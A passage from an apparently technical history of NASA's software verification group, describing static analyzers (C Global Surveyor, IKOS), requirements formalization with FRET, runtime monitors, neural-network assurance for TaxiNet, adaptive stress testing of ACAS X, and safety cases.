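The successor, IKOS, is a library for building analyzers. In *IKOS*, Brat, Navas and colleagues used it to write an array checker in fewer than 600 lines of C++ and ran the checker on four flight control systems. The table shows both tools' results. The running times for C Global Surveyor come from Brat and Venet's *Precise and Scalable Static Program Analysis of NASA Flight Software*.

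| Tool | Program | Lines of code | Time | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C Global Surveyor | Mars Pathfinder | 140,000 | About 1.5 hours | 75% |
| C Global Surveyor | Deep Space 1 | 280,000 | About 3 hours | 79% |
| IKOS | Gen2 | 22,000 | 1 minute 3 seconds | 98% |
| IKOS | Paparazzi | 35,000 | 22 seconds | 99% |
| IKOS | FLTz | 144,000 | 10 minutes 30 seconds | 91% |
| IKOS | Arduplane | 278,000 | 6 minutes 30 seconds | 94% |

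C Global Surveyor was much faster than PolySpace and about as precise, as intended. Its precision of 79% still left 15,103 warnings on Deep Space 1, which would take one person more than six working weeks to check at one minute each. Brat and Venet report a higher precision, about 85%, for the same family of programs.

The tool had more trouble with the software for the Mars Exploration Rovers, whose 540,000 lines took one to two days to analyze. The software stored references to functions as plain integers inside messages, so the analyzer could not determine which function a message would call. It had to assume that more than 10,000 of the roughly 11,600 functions might call one another. Outside the Mars missions, engineers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center got about 85% precision on their own shuttle and space station modules, in minutes on a laptop. On software for the station's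 biology experiments, precision was only 30%, and about 35% of the "certain" errors were not errors. That code used pointers to hardware devices, and the analyzer could not determine the size of the memory they pointed to.

Brat and colleagues state that IKOS usually leaves 1% to 2% of checks as warnings, against about 20% for its predecessor. Their measurements only partly support this, since IKOS left 9% and 6% as warnings in the two larger programs. They also tested IKOS on different software from the Mars code, and on a newer computer. IKOS has a clearer advantage in accepting code as it stands. It reads programs through a version of the widely used GCC compiler, while all three commercial analyzers that the group owned rejected Paparazzi, a drone autopilot. This matters for certification, where developers may not rewrite the code to suit a tool. A supplement to the avionics software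 standard DO-178C lets them use abstract interpretation as evidence.

The best-documented use of IKOS is on BioSentinel, a small spacecraft for space biology that Ames developed. Arthaud reports that IKOS found about 17 real bugs in its flight software. The results for 13 applications total 172 warnings in 13,680 checks, few enough for a person to read them all. One bug was in code that read up to 4,096 bytes and then subtracted 9 from the count. If fewer than nine bytes arrived, the result would be negative, and the copying routine would treat it as a very large positive number.

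Achieving low warning rates took some preparation, including writing about 1,200 lines of code to describe the software framework underneath the applications. IKOS also assumes that a program has a single thread and receives no interrupts, so its "safe" verdicts don't cover errors caused by threads interfering with each other, and the Mars Exploration Rovers had more than a hundred threads. Unlike IKOS, the older C Global Surveyor accounted for threads. IKOS is now used outside NASA as well. According to NASA Spinoff, it has been downloaded more than 1,200 times since 2013 and has been used on control software for industrial machinery such as balers.

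### From English to temporal logic

Static analysis can look for an array error without knowing what a program is for, but checking that an autopilot responds in time requires a formula. The rover experiment had shown that even specialists avoid writing formulas, and the group built FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, to address this. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes a restricted form of English in which every sentence has one exact meaning. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, explains it in words and diagrams, and lets the user simulate it to check whether it means what they intended.

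Take the requirement "when C, the autopilot shall within 3 seconds satisfy R", where C might be "the aircraft is too low" and R "the autopilot commands a climb". FRET splits it into fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Empty | The mode in which the requirement applies (empty means always) |
| Condition | when C | The event that triggers it |
| Component | the autopilot | The part of the system that must respond |
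| Timing | within 3 seconds | The deadline |
| Response | satisfy R | What must become true |

With one time step per second, FRET's reading amounts to

(C → ◇≤3 R) ∧ □((¬C ∧ ○C) → ○◇≤3 R)

where □ again means "at every moment", ○ means "at the next step" and ◇≤3 means "now or within the next 3 seconds". The first part covers the case in which C is true from the start. The second covers every later moment at which C changes from false to true.

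Ordinary English leaves open whether the deadline applies only when C becomes true or at every moment while C is true. A NASA tutorial on FRET uses this ambiguity as an example. Suppose that C is true from second 0 to second 10, and R is true only at second 2. On the first reading, the autopilot has met the requirement. On the second, which is □(C → ◇≤3 R), it has failed, because C is still true at second 3 and R does not occur again. The writer of a FRET requirement has to choose between "when", which has the first meaning, and "whenever", which has the second.

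Real requirements have the same problem. Mavridou's *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* quotes one in which the autopilot must "latch" a pull-up if readings exceed the sensor limits while the pilot is not in control and the system has no failures. The requirement sets no deadline for the pull-up and doesn't specify what ends it.

FRET can be only as reliable as its translation of restricted English into formulas. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022) built a framework for proving that the translation preserves meaning. The explanations and the simulator still matter because such a proof cannot show that the writer picked the right sentence.

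### Checking requirements against a design

Many engineers design control systems in Simulink, where they draw a system as connected blocks and simulate it. The group's CoCoSim tool checks these designs. *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis* explains how CoCoSim is linked to FRET. The user matches each name in a requirement to a signal in the model, and the software translates the formula into a form that CoCoSim can check, or into an extra Simulink block that monitors those signals. If the checker finds inputs that violate the requirement, the software presents the counterexample in the requirement's terms. Engineers can use Simulink's commercial verifier instead of CoCoSim.

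*The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh et al., 2020) applies FRET and CoCoSim to ten industrial problems, each with a Simulink model and requirements in ordinary English. The pull-up requirement comes from one of these problems. Domain experts wrote the requirements without FRET's grammar in mind, so they test the tool harder than examples its developers might invent. The models are also difficult to analyze because they combine continuously varying quantities, physical dynamics and, in some cases, adaptive behavior.

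Other organizations have since connected FRET to their own tools. Adam, Lopez and colleagues (2023) built it into PLCverif, which the physics laboratory CERN uses to verify industrial controller programs.

### Monitors that run with the system

Finished software can violate requirements that its design satisfies, and most flight software is too large to prove correct. A runtime monitor checks the software while it operates. It covers only the current run, but it can call a procedure that puts the system into a safe state. *Formal Methods for Space at NASA Langley*, by Goodloe, Munoz and Perez, describes two tools for building monitors. Copilot, which began in 2008 and is now a joint project of Ames and NASA's Langley Research Center, is a language for describing what to monitor. Ogma connects the resulting monitors to existing systems.

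For the autopilot requirement, the process has four steps:

1. The engineer exports the requirement from FRET and identifies the program variables that represent C and R.
2. Ogma turns the formula into a Copilot specification.
3. Copilot translates the specification into C code that follows MISRA C, a set of rules for safety-critical programs.
4. Ogma packages the monitor for the system it will run on, such as NASA's Core Flight System or the robot software ROS 2. The engineer writes the procedure that the monitor calls when the requirement fails.

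A monitor cannot look ahead, so it needs the requirement in terms of the past. FRET produces past-time formulas for this purpose. With one sample per second, the monitor has to calculate the following at each time t:

```
rise(t)  = C(t) and not C(t-1)
alarm(t) = rise(t-3) and not (R(t-3) or R(t-2) or R(t-1) or R(t))
```

The alarm goes off if C became true three seconds ago and R has not been true since. The calculation needs only the last few samples, so memory use stays fixed however long the flight lasts. Copilot treats every variable as a stream of samples. In an example from the slides by Goodloe and colleagues, a monitor reads an air temperature and calls the procedure "heatoff" if the temperature has risen by more than 25 degrees between samples four times in a row.

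Because the monitor samples the program's state, engineers do not have to add reporting code throughout the program, but the monitor misses anything that happens between samples. If R were true only for half a second between samples, the monitor would raise a false alarm. It also raises the alarm only after the deadline has passed, so where a late response is dangerous, engineers have to monitor a shorter deadline than the real one. NASA has flown Copilot monitors and classed them as mission support software.

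FRET also supplies requirements to R2U2, which monitors a whole vehicle and can look for signs of a security attack. At the closeout workshop in April 2025, Brat listed Boeing and NASA's Johnson Space Center among its users.

### Probabilities and language models

Brat also reported that FRET now accepts probabilistic requirements, which the group added for autonomous systems. An engineer could require, for example, that a camera system detect an obstacle within 3 seconds with a probability of at least 99%. Such a requirement is more realistic for a neural network than one that allows no failures, but it is harder to monitor because a single missed obstacle doesn't violate it. Checking it takes evidence from many encounters.

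Engineers still have to learn FRET's restricted English, and most existing requirements are in ordinary prose. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), including two of FRET's developers, built ARTEMIS, which uses a language model to rewrite free text in structured English and then produces temporal logic from it. They note that language models often get such translations wrong and that checking the results takes a lot of work. The structured English should make checking easier, because an engineer can spot a "when" that should be "whenever" more easily than the same mistake in a formula.

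## Assuring autonomous aircraft and machine learning

To certify flight software under DO-178C, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. This tracing fails for a neural network because its behavior comes from weights, numbers that a training program adjusts until the network does well on a set of examples. An inspector can read every weight without finding the ones that keep an airplane near the center line or ruling out behavior that no requirement calls for.

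The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't practically show that a system meets this target, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Classical assurance therefore also requires engineers to understand critical components almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that engineers consider this level of understanding infeasible for machine learning.

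### A network that learned in flight

The group faced an extreme form of the problem in the early 2000s with the neural controller for a modified F-15. In normal flight, a simple model of the aircraft calculated how to move the control surfaces. If damage made the real motion differ from the intended motion, the network trained on the difference and added a correction. Because the network's weights could change during flight, nobody could inspect their final values before takeoff.

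Gupta and Schumann describe the group's response, the confidence tool, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*. The tool treats the network's weights as uncertain and uses the training data so far to calculate how much that uncertainty could change the output. It then draws a band around the output that should contain the correct value with 95% probability. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the band extends about two standard deviations each way.

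In a simulation by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, a canard (a small surface in front of the wing) failed at 20,000 feet. The band was narrow before the failure, widened sharply, and narrowed again as the network adapted. In one of Gupta and Schumann's runs, a control surface stuck at an angle that brought the aircraft close to its stability limit. The output swung in large waves and the band stayed wide.

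The controller flew in early 2006. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report that two test pilots flew in formation while software held one of the horizontal tail surfaces still. With the network on, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. A confidence band would not necessarily reveal this problem, because a network can settle on an output that interacts badly with the pilot's corrections. The aircraft's main protection was a conventional one, a separate flight-critical computer that enforced limits and ran safety monitors.

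Schumann later discussed the limits of such methods in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked whether formal methods could eventually handle properties like Asimov's laws of robotics. Schumann thought them strong enough for complex systems, but said that many problems had to be solved first, including how to predict human operators. Schumann also expected at least as many errors in a specification as in the code, and knew of no empirical test of how much safer formal methods make a system. Schumann advised combining proofs with testing and with monitoring during operation.

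### TC-4 and the certification guidance

SWS addressed the problem for a wider range of aircraft through a technical challenge called Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance, or TC-4. TC-4 aimed to provide tools for every stage of development, from hazard analysis to operation. The group concentrated on networks that finish training on labeled examples before flight. This excludes controllers like the F-15's, but it means reviewers assess the same network that will fly.

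At the closeout workshop in Washington in April 2025, Brat listed outside organizations for each tool. The table shows four of the tools that deal most directly with autonomy.

| Tool | Purpose | Outside organizations listed |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDNN | Analyze neural networks | Boeing, VMware, FAA, Department of Transportation, SRI, universities |
| AdaStress | Search a simulator for likely failures | General Electric, General Atomics, FAA, DARPA, CERN and others |
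| SysAI | Find the conditions in which a system operates safely | Boeing, FAA, Department of Transportation |
| AdvoCATE | Build safety cases | Boeing, FAA, DARPA, British universities |

The list, headed "Impact", covers very different degrees of use. General Electric has built AdaStress into its testing tools, but its entry for Drishti, a search assistant for certification reviews, records only "interest". SysAI fits a statistical model to test results and uses it to choose further tests that help locate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

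The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning during the project. It covered only Level 1 systems, which support a human who makes the decisions. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat matched the group's tools to EASA's objectives and found several gaps. FRET could not express probabilistic requirements, though the group has since added support for them. The group had not worked out what characterizes a failure in machine learning or how to represent one in a fault analysis. Meanwhile, SWS was planning demonstrations of up to full autonomy, including the delivery of medical supplies.

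In the United States, the group worked with the FAA and with G-34, a committee of the standards body SAE International, on guidelines the two had drafted. Its contribution to G-34 concerned the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The group wants developers to define this domain through data, because test results for a learned component hold only in conditions like those of the test. As of the April 2025 workshop, the group was still working from drafts, and no standard for learned components was as settled as DO-178C.

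### An error table in place of a network

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network, estimates from a camera image how far an airplane is from the center line of a taxiway and which way it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) set out to calculate the chance that the airplane leaves the taxiway, defined as straying more than 8 meters from the center line.

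Each image contains 216,000 numbers, and nobody has a formula for everything a camera might see. The researchers therefore replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They divided position into five zones and heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled images, and counted how often it gave each answer. For heading, the rates were:

| Actual heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
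|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The rest of the system is a simple program. In each cycle, the program draws an estimated position and heading from the tables, the controller commands the airplane to go straight or turn, and the airplane moves. PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, adds up the probabilities of all paths that lead off the taxiway.

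Suppose the airplane is on the center line and pointing straight. TaxiNet places it in the center zone 84.2% of the time, to the left 1.0% and to the right 14.8%. The controller goes straight if both estimates are correct, or if the estimated heading would bring the airplane back to the line from the estimated position. The chance of going straight is

0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.614

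In the other 39% of cycles, the airplane makes a needless turn, usually to the right. It leaves the taxiway soonest if it turns right and then fails twice to correct, which has a probability of 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%. The same sequence starting with a left turn is more than a hundred times less likely, because TaxiNet is much better at recognizing a left heading.

The researchers also added a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Prophecy, a SafeDNN tool, finds patterns in the network's internal values that are associated with large errors. One pattern matched 755 of 5,554 images, and TaxiNet was wrong by more than a meter or 5 degrees on all of them. If an image matches a pattern, the system takes another image, and it stops after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images.

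| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position zone | 62% | 66% |
| Correct heading zone | 70% | 76% |
| Leaves taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Leaves taxiway within 10 moves | 7.9% | 4.6% |

The paper plots its probabilities as graphs, and the last two rows of the table follow from the code it includes. These probabilities would be alarming for a real airplane, but the model is very coarse. It ignores speed, so a move has no fixed length, and one wrong turn can carry the airplane into the next zone. Comparing the columns is therefore more useful than looking at the absolute values.

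The method is weakest where it relies on one set of images. If the set has few examples of a situation, the measured error rate could be far off, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals. This took much more computation than PRISM's analysis, and they could not get beyond three moves within two hours. Calculating the intervals also requires assuming that the images are independent samples of what the airplane will encounter. In the EASA slides, Brat warns that neighboring frames of a video are nearly identical, so splitting them between training and testing makes a network look better than it is. The group's remedy is to divide a video into blocks and discard the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

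Errors may also persist from one image to the next. If the sun is shining into the camera, for example, the second image will probably be as bad as the first. The model assumes instead that errors are independent, so the calculated chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179^10, or about one in 30 million.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume conditions stay the same, and they leave removing that assumption to later work. Three of these researchers also worked on *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), which shows how much the assumption matters. TaxiNet estimated heading correctly 91.25% of the time on one set of bright images and 53.87% of the time on a dark set, so a single table built from both sets would not describe its performance on either.

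They build a separate table for each condition and divide a journey into stretches. For two stretches in a row, the chance of failure is

b₁ + A₁b₂

where b₁ and b₂ give the chance of failing in each stretch from every possible starting state, and A₁ gives the chances of finishing the first stretch in each safe state. A further rule limits the total risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. This answers much of the objection about lighting, but an expert still has to list the conditions and supply images for each. Within a stretch, the model still draws every error afresh.

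### Searching for the most likely failure

An error table needs a small model of everything around the network. AdaStress works with a full simulator instead, and gives up any claim to cover every case. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t, such as a pilot's turn, and sₜ is the state of the simulation, the search tries to maximize

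p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

on condition that the final state is a failure. Without the probabilities, the search would return useless results, since another aircraft can always cause a collision by swerving at the last moment.

AdaStress uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a high reward. At each step the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A run that ends in failure earns a large bonus, and a run that ends safely loses points according to how far it was from failing. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest. For example, two disturbances with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 score higher than two with probabilities of 0.2 each, because the first pair's product is 0.05 and the second's is 0.04.

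The researchers applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA, which was developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS, supplied it as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see. AdaStress therefore controlled only the simulator's random numbers, and returned to an earlier point in a simulation by replaying the same numbers from the start. A near mid-air collision meant two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

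| Search | Starting situations | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | In 18 situations |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | In 25 situations |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 situations |
| TCAS fails but ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 situations |

The 18% can't be read as a failure rate for ACAS X, because the researchers chose starting situations that were likely to end badly and then used a search that steered toward near collisions. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found no near collisions in the same computing time. In other studies, which used large sets of simulated encounters, near collisions were 17% to 54% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS.

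Many of the failures occurred only when pilots flew in unlikely ways, such as first maneuvering against the instruction. The most important failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then instructed every pilot to fly the same climb rate, so the aircraft came together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

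These results depend on a simulator whose sensors had no noise and whose pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones. Both assumptions probably make ACAS X look better than it is. The simulator also left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, which makes ACAS X look worse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this omission and conclude that sudden maneuvers are even rarer than their model predicts. They suggest adding uncertainty to the sensors and the pilots' responses. In the Überlingen collision, which Schumann cited to Muehlhauser, TCAS and an air traffic controller gave pilots conflicting instructions. The simulator cannot reproduce that accident because its pilots always obey the collision-avoidance system.

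Lee and colleagues also say that a search that finds no failure cannot show whether failure is impossible or the search missed it. AdaStress is therefore better at finding problems than at supporting a claim of safety. SWS partly funded its later use on flight management software, described in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020).

### A safety case for an encounter with another aircraft

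A regulator needs more than a collection of test results. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AdvoCATE lets engineers build one and link it to their hazard analysis. Brat's closeout slides give the example of an autonomous aircraft that meets a small private airplane:

| Outcome | Initial risk | Controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
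| Near mid-air collision | 2B (hazardous, probable) | Detect and avoid, flight termination | 2D |
| Mid-air collision | 1B (catastrophic, probable) | The same | 2D |

The number stands for severity and the letter for likelihood, with D less likely than B. To justify the last column, a minimal safety case would need at least four claims:

1. The aircraft detects the other airplane in time. Detection rates for each kind of light and weather could support this.
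2. After detection, its maneuver keeps the two apart. AdaStress searches could look for counterexamples.
3. If the maneuver fails, flight termination prevents the collision. Tests of the termination system could support this.
4. No single fault disables both controls. This takes an analysis of the parts they share.

The fourth claim would be easy to leave out, because every hazard would still have controls and every control would still have evidence. But leaving it out could hide much of the risk, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that a dangerous encounter occurs once in 1,000 flights, that detect and avoid fails in 1% of encounters, and that termination then fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million flights. If a fault in a shared sensor also disables both controls in one encounter out of 200, it adds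 five in a million, making the true risk six times the stated one.

In Brat's table, the controls for a mid-air collision reduce both its likelihood and its severity, from catastrophic to hazardous, but the table doesn't show how they reduce the severity. Detect and avoid makes a collision less likely but no less severe. Flight termination might reduce the severity, but a full safety case would have to explain how.

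The group addresses incomplete arguments with dynamic safety cases, which engineers keep updating after the aircraft enters service. AdvoCATE links problems in operation to the hazards and claims they affect, so engineers can see which parts of the argument no longer hold. The group demonstrated this in March 2021 on a center-line tracking system that used neural networks. This approach should work well when a claim turns out to be false, such as an overly optimistic detection rate, but a missing claim is harder to catch because no measurement is attached to it.

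Another of the group's tools, MIKA, searches historical records for hazards that engineers might overlook, but few such records existed for machine learning. In the EASA slides, Brat noted that the group's work on classifying failures relied on safety reports, and that the group had none for AI-based systems.
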